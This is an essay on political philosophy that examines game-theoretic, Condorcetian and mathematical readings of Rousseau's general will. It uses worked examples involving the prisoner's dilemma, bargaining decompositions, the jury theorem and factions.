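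Van der Veen accepts their second and third claims but objects to the first because he thinks it treats all the rules in G as equally just, although they can distribute benefits very differently. In the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Rousseau was wary of changes that benefited everyone but benefited the rich far more, because he thought growing inequality would eventually destroy the bond between citizens. Van der Veen infers that Rousseau would have wanted the gains from co-operation spread as equally as possible.

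Strictly, Runciman and Sen's first claim is only that every rule in G is just, and one just rule may still be better than another. But van der Veen has found a real gap, and the village from the earlier table shows how large it is. The well alone benefits all three neighbours equally. The well and the school together are worth 11 to Anna, 10 to Bruno and 2 to Clara, so everyone still does better than with neither, and a vote would choose the pair over the well alone by two to one. If the village combines the well with Bruno's tax exemption, Bruno gets 13 and the other two get nothing, so he has his privilege even though nobody is worse off than with no agreement.

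Rousseau's own test, equal treatment of all citizens, rules out that last bargain. Runciman and Sen quote him as saying that the general will tends towards equality. In their game, however, the equality comes from the prosecutor, who makes both prisoners the same offer. If both stayed silent and one got two years and the other five, both would still gain by the contract, but one would save four years and the other only one. Basu takes the worry about Pareto-optimality further, arguing that a society that mercilessly exploits one group may well be Pareto-optimal, because any relief for that group would leave its exploiters worse off. Runciman and Sen never claimed that Pareto-optimality was enough for justice. But their remaining requirement, that no one should end up a loser, protects people only from doing worse than they would have done without the rule.

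### The missing arithmetic

Runciman and Sen never quote the cancellation passage in their article. They quote the claim that opens the same chapter, that the general will always tends to the public advantage, but then turn to other parts of the book. They reconstruct the distinction between the two wills but do not explain the subtraction that is supposed to lead from one to the other.

Later writers connected Runciman and Sen's article to Rousseau's mathematical analogy. Dagger cited it in 1981 simply as an explanation of the general will through the prisoner's dilemma, but Dobrescu, who prefers a reading based on calculus, lists it among several attempts to save the analogy. He objects that such readings use only half of it. They keep the cancelling pluses and minuses as a metaphor for reaching the best collective choice, but do not explain how the cancelling produces a "sum of differences".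 He argues that they therefore cannot explain why the general will emerges under some conditions and gradually fades under others.

This criticism is a little unfair to Runciman and Sen, since they did not set out to explain Rousseau's sentence about pluses and minuses. But it is a reasonable demand to make of anyone who uses their game to explain it, and one can test whether the game meets that demand by looking for Rousseau's quantities in the table of prison sentences.

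The best candidates for the pluses and minuses are the two prisoners' wishes to be the only one who confesses. Compared with both staying silent, confessing alone shortens a prisoner's sentence by one year and lengthens the other's by eight. The wishes cannot both come true, so in a loose sense they destroy one another. But they do not cancel numerically, because adding the changes from both outcomes leaves each prisoner seven years worse off.

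The differences are easier to find. Each prisoner serves six years without the contract and two with it, a difference of four, so the sum of the differences is eight. This is at least a sum of real subtractions, each based on one prisoner's own interests. But Runciman and Sen don't use the total in their test, which they apply to each prisoner separately. In the village, the school has a larger sum than the well, but the well passes the test on its own and the school fails because it leaves Clara worse off.

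Dobrescu's point about degrees is even harder to answer. Rousseau's result becomes less general as factions grow, but a two-player game cannot represent factions. Adding a third player and letting two players make a binding agreement at the third's expense would represent a faction well enough. The test would still give only a yes or a no, since a rule either leaves somebody worse off or it doesn't. It cannot represent a result becoming somewhat less general, or Rousseau's belief that many small differences are better than a few large ones.

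## Shared and opposed interests in later game theory, 1970 to 2013

The philosopher Virginia Held explained the general will in terms of Pareto-optimality in *The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (1970), which Dagger cites alongside Runciman and Sen's article. But Pareto-optimality usually leaves several outcomes to choose from, as it does in the prisoners' game, and some of them can be very unequal.

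Suppose Anna and Bruno can share 100 coins if they agree how to divide them, and get 10 each if they don't. Every division of the full 100 is Pareto-optimal, because one of them can get more only if the other gets less. If each must get at least 10, 81 whole-coin divisions remain, from 10 for Anna and 90 for Bruno to the reverse. An even split is one of them, but the Pareto condition does not rank it above the others.

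Rousseau gives a reason to stay fairly close to it. In Book II he writes that no citizen should be rich enough to buy another, and none so poor that he must sell himself. He does not ask for equal wealth, but he says that because circumstances always tend to destroy equality, legislation should always tend to maintain it. At the start of Book I he also promises to keep justice and utility together, by looking for rules that are both rightful and in people's interest. According to *Rousseau's Designs* in the Claremont Review of Books, Hilail Gildin's 1983 commentary on the *Social Contract* explains at some length both this promise and Rousseau's related proposal to take people as they are. Pareto-optimality covers the utility of people as they are, but not the question of right.

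### A limit on inequality

Van der Veen tried to combine mutual advantage and equality in one rule. He calls Runciman and Sen's reading liberal because it derives the common good from private interests as they stand. He contrasts it with that of the political theorist Judith Shklar, who in 1969 called the general will "the will against inequality". She thought preventing inequality was the greatest single interest people in society share.

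To simplify the problem, van der Veen compares one representative rich person with one representative poor person and measures how well off each is on a single index of goods. He gives the general will two principles. Under the first, a law must make both people better off than they are now and keep the poor person's position from falling below a certain fraction of the rich person's. A law is rejected if another law that meets these conditions would be better for both people. Under the second principle, the general will chooses the most equal of the remaining laws.

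Suppose the poor person must have at least half as much as the rich one, and the citizens are considering four laws.

| | Rich person | Poor person | Poor person's position as a share of the rich person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Law A | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Law B | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Law C | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| Law D | 13 | 9 | 69% |

All four laws make both people better off, but Law A breaks the limit. Law D stays within it, but both people would do better under B or C. That leaves B and C, and C is better under the second principle because it is more equal.

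Law A would give both people more than Law C, and a poor majority that simply wanted more goods would vote for it. Van der Veen accepts that citizens must sometimes give up the largest mutual gains to avoid immoderate inequality. His ordering puts the present state above every law that breaks the limit. If Law A were the only proposal, the general will would keep the two people at 10 and 6 instead of giving them 30 and 12.

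His main defence is that growing inequality eventually destroys the gains from co-operation. As it grows, he argues, the poor become willing to accept a loss if the rich lose more, the rich take advantage of the poor wherever they can, and laws such as taxes become hard to enforce. This fear is reasonable, but if it is correct, the figures of 30 and 12 are too high because they leave out the later damage. With better estimates, the test of mutual advantage might rule out Law A without a separate limit on inequality.

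The result also depends heavily on where the limit lies. If it is zero, the rule chooses Law A, and van der Veen treats Runciman and Sen's reading as roughly this case. If the poor person must have nine tenths of what the rich person has, none of the four laws passes. He places Shklar near this end, where the assembly has hardly any laws left to make. He finds nothing in the idea of the common good that sets this limit. He also expects a people that keeps passing mutually advantageous laws to approach any limit eventually, because large gains usually come with more inequality. He therefore thinks the general will gradually undermines the conditions it needs.

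### Where the payoffs come from

Van der Veen's poor citizens at first want more goods, but later want the rich to have less. A game table cannot represent this change because it takes the players' aims as given. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen put more weight on how people come to have their aims. In *Reflections on Rousseau*, a discussion of several recent studies, Cohen (1986) identifies three of Rousseau's central themes: a social order should encourage its members' autonomy, institutions do much to shape people's motives and self-understanding, and egalitarian and democratic institutions best accommodate both points.

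If institutions shape motives, the payoffs in a table partly reflect the laws people already live under. A prisoner who grew up among people who despise informers might find betraying his partner as bad as five more years in prison. He would then stay silent whatever his partner did, just as he would if a third party threatened him with five more years for betrayal. If both prisoners feel this way, they no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. A lawgiver who relied on the table to choose laws would therefore have to decide whether to use the payoffs people have now or those they would have under the new laws.

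The cancellation passage supports the game theorists on this point, since Rousseau subtracts from the citizens' existing wills without first improving them. But Cohen's theme fits much of the rest of the book, especially the lawgiver's work of forming a people.

Scott credits Cohen with the name "social autonomy" for a family of readings that understand the general will in terms of citizens' freedom. *Autonomy and Happiness in Rousseau's Justification of the State* (2016) argues that these readings neglect the happiness people get from taking part in a political community, treating it only as a motive for citizens to obey when it also helps make the state legitimate.

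The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* likewise distinguishes the common good from both Pareto-optimality and total welfare. In one of its examples, academic freedom is part of a university's common good because its members' relationship requires them to care for it together. A payoff table could include the benefit each member gets from academic freedom, but not this requirement.

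### Splitting the prisoners' game

Van der Veen also comments on the cancellation passage, dividing each person's will into a particular and a general component. The particular component covers the conflicting interests that people cannot reconcile, and the general component covers what they turn out to have in common after proper discussion. He thinks that although the language of pluses and minuses suggests a mechanical procedure, people can tell what has cancelled only after the discussion. He does not explain how to measure either component.

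For a game with two players, a simple formula does this. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split every such game into a co-operative part, in which both players get the same payoff, and a competitive part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If an outcome is worth *a* to the first player and *b* to the second, the shared part is half the sum and the opposed part is half the difference:

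a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

b = (a + b)/2 − (a − b)/2

Kalai and Kalai wanted to explain bargaining and arbitration, not Rousseau. Their formula only illustrates his cancellation passage, but it gives an exact case of pluses and minuses that cancel. The payoffs in the prisoners' game are years in prison, so smaller numbers are better.

| Outcome | Sentences | Shared part for each prisoner | Opposed part for the first prisoner | Opposed part for the second prisoner |
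|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second confesses | 10, 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Only the first confesses | 1, 10 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| Both confess | 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If only the shared part counted, the first prisoner would stay silent whatever the second did, because he would serve 2 years instead of 5.5 if the second stayed silent, and 5.5 instead of 6 if the second confessed. He would confess if only the opposed part counted, because confessing would save him 4.5 years in either case.

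In the actual game, the first prisoner has to weigh both parts. If the second prisoner stays silent, the opposed part favours confessing by 4.5 years and the shared part favours silence by 3.5, so confessing saves the first prisoner 1 year. If the second prisoner confesses, the opposed part still favours confessing by 4.5 years, but the shared part favours silence by only 0.5, so confessing saves the first prisoner 4 years.

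Adding the two prisoners' sentences for any outcome cancels the opposed parts and leaves twice the shared part.

This is closer to Rousseau's sentence than Russell's version is, which worked only if people's private interests happened to balance. Here the opposed interests always balance, because the shared part is the average of the two payoffs and the differences from an average add to zero. Nobody has to know the common interest beforehand to subtract the rest.

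However, we learn nothing new about people's interests from a balance that follows from the definition of an average, and the remainder is again just the sum of the particular wills. The split is more useful if we follow Runciman and Sen in treating the will of all as the result of separate choices. It then helps explain why those choices lead to a bad result, because each prisoner lets his opposed interest outweigh the shared one.

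In the formula, Rousseau's word "differences" also describes what cancels (the difference between the payoffs) rather than what remains (half their sum).

### Sacrifice and compensation

The shared part can be large even when one person loses. Suppose one law would give Anna 10 and take 2 from Bruno, a second would give each of them 3, and both would get 0 without a law. The shared part is 4 under the first law and 3 under the second, so a rule based only on the shared part would select the first. Runciman and Sen's reading would exclude that law because it leaves Bruno worse off than he would be with no agreement.

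Rousseau would probably have objected too. In his *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755), he writes that one of the most hateful ideas tyranny has invented is that a government may sacrifice an innocent person for the safety of the many. He says that all have pledged their goods and lives to defend each person, rather than one person having to perish for everyone.

The choice between the two laws also depends on how Bruno's points compare with Anna's. If each of his points should count double, the first law is worth 10 to Anna and −4 to Bruno, and the second is worth 3 and 6. The second law now has the higher total, 9 against 6, although neither person's preferences have changed. The Pareto test avoids this problem because it uses only each person's own ranking of the outcomes. Prison sentences are measured in a common unit, but a year in prison may be much worse for one prisoner than for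 the other.

Kalai and Kalai let the players compensate each other with money. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. If the second went to the airport instead, their combined earnings would rise from $400 to $680, but his own would fall from $100 to $80.

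The largest shared part in this game is $340 each. Kalai and Kalai add to it the result of playing the opposed part as a separate game, in which the first vendor gains $100 and the second loses $100, so the solution is $440 for the first and $240 for the second. To reach it, the first vendor works alone at the beach, earns $600 and pays the second $160. Each is $140 better off than when they compete.

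Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that all the major solutions of this type, including John Nash's and Reinhard Selten's, agree when players can transfer payoffs in this way. If Anna transferred between 5 and 7 of her 10 points to Bruno in the same way, both would do at least as well under the first law as under the equal one.

With compensation, though, the opposed part does affect the result. It determines how much one vendor pays the other, and so preserves the first vendor's advantage. One of Kalai and Kalai's conditions on a solution requires such an advantage to be preserved. If one player's payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome, that player must also get more in the solution. Van der Veen's second principle instead favours the more equal of two acceptable results.

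Kalai and Kalai state that their solution requires binding agreements, side payments and players who care only about the expected amount of money. Prisoners, for example, cannot compensate each other by serving part of each other's sentences. Even where people can pay each other, the resulting law may not be one that Rousseau would accept. In the village from the earlier examples, Bruno's tax exemption is worth 10 to him and costs Anna and Clara 3 each. If he pays them 4 each, he is 2 better off and they are each 1 better off. Everyone would then vote for the exemption, but it would fail Rousseau's test of equal treatment because it favours one named citizen.

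### Rousseau's hunters and larger groups

People may fail to co-operate even when their interests are not opposed. In Rousseau's example from the *Discourse on Inequality*, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their places. If one leaves to chase a passing rabbit, the others lose the stag. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) treats this as an *assurance game*, in which each player does best if everyone co-operates but has reason to co-operate only if he expects the others to do so.

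Suppose two hunters each get 4 if they both hunt the stag and 2 if they both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts rabbits, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. The shared part is 4 if both hunt the stag, 2 if both hunt rabbits, and 1.5 if they do different things. Even if each hunter cared only about the shared part, one who expected the other to hunt rabbits would do the same, because 2 is more than 1.5. So they could both keep hunting rabbits even though their interests no longer conflicted.

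A vote on a binding rule would solve this, since both would choose the stag. But *Assuring Cooperation* adds that enforcement raises the same difficulty. People have reason to fear an authority only if they think enough others will fear it, because otherwise it has no power. The third party meant to hold the two prisoners to their contract would need this kind of trust among the members of a whole society.

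Splitting a game into shared and opposed parts is also only one way to decompose it. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) notes that every two-player game can be divided in exactly one way into a game of identical payoffs and a zero-sum game. *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory* (2015) describes another decomposition, for games in which two players have two choices each. It separates payoffs that determine what self-interested players will do, payoffs that make no difference to their strategy, and payoffs that influence behaviour in other ways. This decomposition does not require one player's pluses to cancel the other's minuses, so whether a reader finds Rousseau's cancelling in the prisoners' game depends on the method chosen.

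Rousseau was also writing about a whole people, and the averaging method still works for larger groups. In the village, it counts the well, worth 3 to each neighbour, as an entirely shared interest, and the road, worth 9, −4 and −5, as an entirely opposed one. But like plain addition, it favours Bruno's tax exemption even if he pays no compensation, and its result doesn't change if the neighbours form factions.

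*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the bargaining solution to any number of players. For every group the players could form, whether or not anyone has formed it, the method subtracts the outsiders' payoffs from the members'. The calculation would therefore be the same for Rousseau's 1,000 independent citizens as for the same citizens in ten associations of 100.

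## Votes as judgments whose errors cancel, 1785 to 1989

In Book IV of the *Social Contract*, Rousseau asks how someone who voted against a law can still be free when he has to obey it. He answers that citizens were voting on whether the proposal conformed to the general will, which is their own will, and not on whether they liked it. The count of the votes gives the answer. If the opinion contrary to mine wins, Rousseau writes, this proves only that I was mistaken, and that what I took for the general will was not. In game theory, by contrast, a player can end up with a bad result but cannot be wrong about what each outcome is worth to him.

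These votes are judgments, not preferences. Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, explains the difference with meteorologists, whose forecasts we can rank by how often they come true. A preference for rain is neither accurate nor inaccurate. If Rousseau's citizens vote as forecasters do, their mistakes could cancel in the assembly, and their interests would not have to balance.

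### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet worked out the probabilities in a 1785 essay on majority decisions. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet*, explain that he wanted to know when a majority's decision is probably true, and that by "true" he meant best by some ideal standard.

His result, the *jury theorem*, needs several assumptions, which Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, list. There are exactly two alternatives, one of them correct, and neither is likelier to be correct before the vote. The voters choose independently, each has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and a simple majority decides. With an odd number of voters N, the probability that the majority is right is

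P = the sum of C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), for every k from (N + 1)/2 to N.

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of N. If Anna, Bruno and Clara are each right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432. Their majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, which is higher than the probability for any one of them alone.

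Under the theorem, as the number of voters grows, P approaches 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below 0.5.

| Number of voters | Majority right if p = 0.55 | Majority right if p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

To see where the cancelling comes in, suppose instead that 101 citizens know the right answer and 900 toss a coin. On average a citizen is still right about 55% of the time, as in the middle column. The 900 guesses nearly cancel, typically leaving a surplus of about 30 votes for one side, too few to outweigh the 101 informed votes. The informed minority would lose less than once in 2,000 rounds of voting.

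The votes also cancel in a more exact way. Suppose we know how the votes fell and want the odds that the majority is right. Each vote for its choice multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), and each vote against divides them by the same number. Two opposed votes therefore leave the odds where they were, and

odds that the majority is right = (p/(1 − p))^m,

where m is the margin. This gives a reason for cancelling that plain vote-counting lacked, since a matched pair of votes contains no evidence either way. It also means that a vote of 501 to 500 is no better evidence than a vote of 2 to 1. If p is 0.55, both majorities are right with probability 0.55.

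Rousseau's conclusion about the outvoted citizen is stronger than this. A citizen who loses by 501 to 500 has a 45% chance of having been right. If he loses by 551 to 450, the odds against him are more than 600 million to one, which is still not proof that he was wrong. Rousseau does take some account of the margin, since he says later in the same chapter that the graver the question, the closer the winning opinion should come to unanimity.

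### Linking Condorcet to Rousseau

The theorem had little influence until the Scottish economist Duncan Black drew attention to Condorcet's work in *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958). Hatch cites the British philosopher Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965) as an early case of a philosopher using the theorem to suggest that a majority vote, under the right conditions, is likely to identify the common good. A year earlier, Barry had stressed how demanding Rousseau's conditions were. The general will applied only in a small state whose citizens had political virtue and were roughly equal in wealth, and only to matters that affected all of them.

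In 1988 the American social scientists Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld developed the comparison between Rousseau and Condorcet in *Rousseau's General Will: A Condorcetian Perspective*. They argued that Rousseau's citizens give their opinions on a question of fact, what the general will is, and that the majority's answer is an imperfect but usually reliable guide to it. They also used Condorcet's jury theorem to explain why Rousseau feared factions and wanted citizens to decide without communicating.

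The philosophers David Estlund and Jeremy Waldron replied the following year, and Grofman and Feld answered them in the same issue of the journal. In this exchange, *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (1989), Estlund, Waldron and colleagues agreed that Rousseau's voters are looking for a right answer but disagreed about how much of his theory Condorcet's mathematics can explain.

One question was whether Rousseau could have had the theorem in mind. Grofman and Feld suggested that Rousseau might have heard of Condorcet's ideas from d'Alembert, a friend of both men. Estlund pointed out that Condorcet and d'Alembert did not become associated until 1765, three years after the *Social Contract* appeared. He thought it much more likely that Rousseau had influenced Condorcet, who mentioned Rousseau approvingly in notes published by 1785. But those notes do not refer to any particular doctrine,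 so the case for this influence rests mainly on the dates and on the similarity between the two men's books.

### What blocs do to the majority

The theorem gives a precise meaning to Rousseau's remark that, once factions form, there are only as many voters as associations. Suppose again that 1,001 citizens judge a proposal independently and that each is right with probability 0.55. The majority is then right about 99.9% of the time. Now suppose that the citizens form three blocs of almost equal size, and that each bloc follows a leader who is no better a judge than anyone else. Any two blocs can outvote the third, so the assembly is right when at least two of the three leaders are:

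0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 0.575.

The citizens still cast 1,001 ballots, each right with probability 0.55, but the chance of a wrong decision has risen from less than one in a thousand to more than four in ten. If one bloc grows to 501 members, its leader decides every vote, and the assembly is right only 55% of the time. Plain addition, by contrast, could not account for factions at all.

Estlund objected that the damage depends on how a bloc decides its vote. The calculation assumes that the members defer to a leader. If each of the three blocs instead holds an internal vote and follows the majority, each is right about 97% of the time and the assembly about 99.7%, so the factions do almost no harm. Estlund wondered whether such democratic factions might even improve the result, because each member would vote according to the group's judgment, which is more reliable than the member's own.

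In their reply, Grofman and Feld showed that this cannot happen when all the voters are equally good judges and better than chance, because no voting rule then does better than a simple majority. They worked through the example of nine people in three groups of three. The two methods can give different results only when two groups split 2–1 the same way and the third votes 3–0 the other way, so that four voters defeat five. With p at 0.6, the nine are right 73% of the time if they vote directly and just under 72% if they vote through the groups. A majority faction does more harm, since the assembly is right only 68% of the time if five of the nine settle the matter among themselves and then vote together. In the worst case, a clique controls a faction that controls a larger faction, and so on up to a majority, and the assembly's decisions are then no better than an average member's, however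 large the assembly is.

The answer changes if some citizens are better judges than others. Suppose three of the nine are right with probability 0.9 and the other six with probability 0.6. A simple majority is right 91% of the time. If the three best judges form a ruling coalition with two of the others, the decision is right 94% of the time, but if five of the weaker judges form one, the figure falls to 68%. A faction can therefore improve the decision if it gives better judges more weight. Rousseau gives no reason to expect factions to do this, and he would have objected to this one on other grounds too.

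Estlund's other objection is that members of a faction no longer answer the same question as everyone else. They vote on what is good for the faction, so their votes contain no judgments about the common interest, which are what the theorem pools. He cites Rousseau's description in Book IV of a man who sells his vote and says that a measure benefits a certain person or party, instead of saying that it benefits the state. Grofman and Feld agreed that answering a different question was a serious harm. Estlund's objection also explains why Rousseau says that a faction's will is general for its members and particular for the state. But in the next sentence Rousseau complains that the number of voters has fallen, and the calculation with three blocs explains that complaint better.

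### Talking before the vote

Estlund and Waldron both denied that the independence assumption justifies Rousseau's ban on communication in its most literal form. Estlund observed that Rousseau only says what would happen if informed citizens did not communicate, not that they can find the general will in no other way. In Estlund's view, the danger is deference, and people can talk without deferring to one another.

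Waldron argued that independence concerns the moment of voting. Votes are dependent if Bruno votes for a measure just because Anna does. If Anna persuades him with an argument, she has changed how well he judges. The theorem applies wherever his competence came from, so it can be measured after the discussion. Grofman and Feld accepted that voters can talk to each other and still be independent. They had meant only that one voter's chance of being right does not depend on whether another voter is right.

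This condition is stricter than Waldron's, as his own example of citizens who read the same newspapers can show. Suppose a newspaper is right about nine proposals in ten and all 1,001 citizens believe it. Nobody copies anyone else's vote, and each citizen is right 90% of the time. But they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is also right only 90% of the time. If each citizen had judged independently and been right only 55% of the time, the majority would have been right 99.9% of the time. Discussion can spread a false belief through an assembly in the same way, even if everyone argues in good faith. It can also correct mistakes, and a citizen who hears several conflicting arguments is in a better position than one who reads a single newspaper.

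The calculation therefore supports a weaker rule than *aucune communication*. Citizens may exchange reasons, as long as they do not end up relying on the same few sources.

### Voters who are usually wrong

Waldron worried most about the right-hand column of the table. If each voter is right with probability 0.45, adding more voters makes the assembly almost certain to choose wrongly. Condorcet's explanation, which Waldron quotes, is that voters who do worse than a coin toss must be subject to prejudices. Condorcet also feared that a very large assembly could not consist of very enlightened people.

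If Condorcet was right about that, a larger assembly is not always better. Suppose 101 citizens, each with a 0.55 probability of being right, admit 900 others, and the average probability falls to 0.49. The probability that the majority is right then falls from 84% to about 26%.

The voters also cannot tell from the result whether their average probability of being right is above or below one half. Goodin and Estlund note in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that if 60% of a large electorate vote one way, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the average voter is right with probability 0.6 or 0.4. The majority is almost certainly right in the first case and almost certainly wrong in the second.

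Rousseau was not confident that citizens would be good judges. In Book II he calls the people a blind multitude that rarely knows what is good for it, and says that the judgment guiding the general will is not always enlightened. Waldron stresses that these people ask what the common good requires and get it wrong, rather than voting selfishly.

Waldron considers four remedies for voters' lack of competence. Condorcet wanted to limit an unenlightened people to questions about security, liberty and property, where a direct personal interest could inform everyone. Rousseau similarly has citizens vote only on general laws and leave decisions about particular persons to the government. Condorcet also suggested that the people elect representatives who are better judges than themselves, but Rousseau thought that a people with representatives was no longer free. Rousseau's own remedy was the lawgiver,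 whom Waldron finds too mythical to help with the competence of real voters. Waldron prefers the fourth remedy, public discussion, though he admits that it can also confirm prejudices. Grofman and Feld found his case plausible but saw little evidence that discussion improves decisions beyond the statistical benefit of large numbers.

Rousseau himself adds a condition to what he says about the outvoted citizen. The vote declares the general will, he writes, only while all the characteristics of the general will are still in the majority. He doesn't list these characteristics. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan proposed four conditions in 2000, which Hatch sets out:

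- The citizens deliberate about a perfectly general matter.
- Their conclusions apply equally to all citizens.
- All citizens take part.
- All of them think for themselves.

The last of these is close to Condorcet's requirement of independence. Condorcet also requires that a citizen be more likely to be right than wrong. None of the four conditions ensures this, and Rousseau comes closest to it in his phrase about a people that is adequately informed. Sreenivasan accepts that the four together do not guarantee a vote for the common good.

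### Is there a right answer to find?

The theorem applies only if something other than the vote makes one answer correct. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) denies that Rousseau believed in such a standard. On this reading, the majority's opinion is the general will, not just strong evidence of it. The outvoted citizen was mistaken in the same way as someone who predicts the wrong election winner. Unlike the theorem, this reading explains why Rousseau treats being outvoted as proof of error.

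The view that whatever the majority decides is the general will is hard to reconcile with Rousseau's condition that the majority must still have the characteristics of the general will. If the view were right, he would not need the condition. He also says that the people can be deceived, and that the general will survives unaltered when citizens vote for their private interests. These passages favour Condorcet's assumption, but Rousseau still claims more certainty than the theorem can support.

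Estlund raised a different doubt, based on Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings. Suppose Anna's interests rank the well above the road and the road above the school. Bruno's rank the road first, then the school, then the well, and Clara's rank the school first, then the well, then the road. Two of the three are better served by the well than by the road, two by the road than by the school, and two by the school than by the well, so the majority comparisons form a cycle. Grofman and Feld had argued that this kind of problem affects only voting procedures, and that the general will could exist even if a vote reflected it imperfectly. Estlund answered that if the common interest is itself some function of individual interests, Arrow's proof applies to the common interest too. He left open one reply, that people whose interests conflict in certain ways are not a political community,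 so nobody should expect them to have a common good.

Grofman and Feld responded that such circles are unlikely when voters apply a shared standard. If the well is much better than the school and the road ranks between them, more voters should notice the large difference than either of the smaller ones. The well would then beat the school by more than it beats the road, and the three measures would fall into a consistent order. This holds only if citizens mostly judge by the same standard, and Estlund's example of conflicting interests leaves that in doubt.

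Someone who doesn't think a vote has a correct answer can still defend majority rule with a theorem that mathematicians have named after Rousseau. Waldorp, Marsman and Borsboom (2020), in *Reliability of decisions based on tests*, describe Rousseau's criterion as requiring a decision to match the input. In an election, the best rule by this criterion is the one that agrees with the most votes.

To prove this, write each vote as +1 or −1, let S be their sum, and let the decision D also be +1 or −1. The number of votes that agree with the decision minus the number that disagree is D × S, which is largest when D has the same sign as S, as it does under majority rule. If three people vote at random, majority rule agrees with 2.25 of them on average, whereas letting one of them decide agrees with only 2. Dividing the nine voters into three groups also fails the criterion, because four of them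 can sometimes defeat five. But the criterion measures only agreement, so majority rule satisfies it even if every voter is wrong.

### Private interests and mistaken judgments

The jury theorem fits Book IV better than it fits the cancellation passage. Bertram (2012), in *Rousseau's Legacy in Two Conceptions of the General Will*, notes that readers who think Rousseau's chapter anticipates Condorcet look to its last two paragraphs, which concern citizens who do not communicate and the effect of factions. He thinks even that connection is tenuous. The pluses and minuses come in the paragraph before, where Rousseau subtracts from particular wills and says that the will of all considers private interest. A citizen who wants to use the turnpike without paying has not made a mistake about the common good, and he may know that an even charge would be fairer.

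Canon, in *Three General Wills in Rousseau*, reads the cancellation passage as describing what citizens' interests have in common, and Book IV as describing how an assembly tries to judge it. Canon takes the will of all to be the result of a vote in which people state their private preferences. Private interest still matters when citizens vote as judges, because a law that is bad for one citizen cannot be good for everyone, and each citizen usually knows more about their own case than others do. This is a sensible account of how interests can serve as evidence, but it makes the will of all and the general will answers to different questions, so cancelling cannot turn one into the other. Rousseau, however, says that the general will remains when we subtract from "these same wills".

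Waldron and Estlund each suggest a way to bring private interests into the theorem. For Waldron, a good judge is guided by the interests he shares with everyone else, and a bad judge by interests that conflict with theirs. We could then define p as the probability that a citizen's strongest interest favours the same choice as the common interest. The theorem would work with entirely selfish voters if their interests were independent and p was above one half. In Canon's turnpike example, however, 51 citizens out of 100 gain from the unfair exemption, so p is 0.49 and the majority chooses wrongly.

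Estlund's suggestion is closer to the cancellation passage, and in a note he offers it as a possible reading of the pluses and minuses. People who try to judge the common good tend to lean towards their own advantage, but when there are many of them, their small biases run in different directions and offset one another. Suppose the village ought to spend 50 on its road, and 1,000 citizens give honest estimates that lean by up to 10 in either direction, depending on how often they use the road. The middle estimate will be close to 50. But if 600 heavy users agree to say 60, the middle estimate is 60.

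In this version, private interests cancel, a common interest remains, and factions spoil the result. Rousseau's "small differences" can also be read naturally as the distances between the citizens' estimates and the right one. But this works only if the biases are about equally strong in both directions, and Russell needed the same luck with private interests. If most of the village uses the road every day, the middle estimate will be too high even without a faction. Estlund's citizens are also already trying to find the common good before anything cancels, whereas Rousseau starts from particular wills. Dobrescu claims that his reading of the passage as calculus does better than the jury theorem. To do better here, it would have to start from wills that make no attempt to judge the common good.

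## The sum of differences as calculus, 1949 to 2010

Dobrescu's calculus reading of the cancellation passage holds only if Rousseau chose the words "sum" and "differences" with some mathematical precision. Rousseau did use technical terms elsewhere in the *Social Contract*. The best evidence of how precisely he meant his mathematics is the first chapter of Book III, where he uses ratios to compare the sovereign, the government and the citizens, and works through an example with 10,000 people.

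### The square root of the sovereign

Marcel Françon, a Harvard scholar of French literature who had first studied the sciences, explained the chapter in a 1949 article for the history of science journal *Isis*. According to Kingston University's *Synopsis of Marcel Françon, ‘Le langage mathématique de Jean-Jacques Rousseau’*, he thought it was difficult for modern readers because some of Rousseau's terms have changed meaning and because Rousseau uses *rapport* both for a mathematical ratio and for a relation in the ordinary sense.

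Rousseau wants the three parts of the state to form a *continued proportion*, in which the first quantity is to the second as the second is to the third. If A is the sovereign, B the government and C a single subject, then

A/B = B/C, so B² = A × C.

The sovereign is all the citizens together. In a state of 10,000 citizens, A is therefore 10,000 and C is 1, which makes B 100, the square root of A. If the state grew to 1,000,000 citizens, B would have to rise to 1,000. Rousseau concludes that the right form of government depends on the state's size.

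He also says that the *exposant* expresses the ratio of sovereign to subject. The word now means "exponent", which makes the sentence baffling. Françon used an encyclopaedia entry by d'Alembert to show that it then meant "quotient", so Rousseau is only dividing 10,000 by 1. As the quotient grows, the subject and the sovereign become more unequal, and each subject has less freedom.

Rousseau could use mathematical terms correctly, but he did not expect anyone to govern by them. He imagines a critic who mocks him for finding the size of a government by taking the square root of the population. Rousseau replies that the number of people is only an example, and that the ratios depend on the amount of activity in the state, which has many causes.

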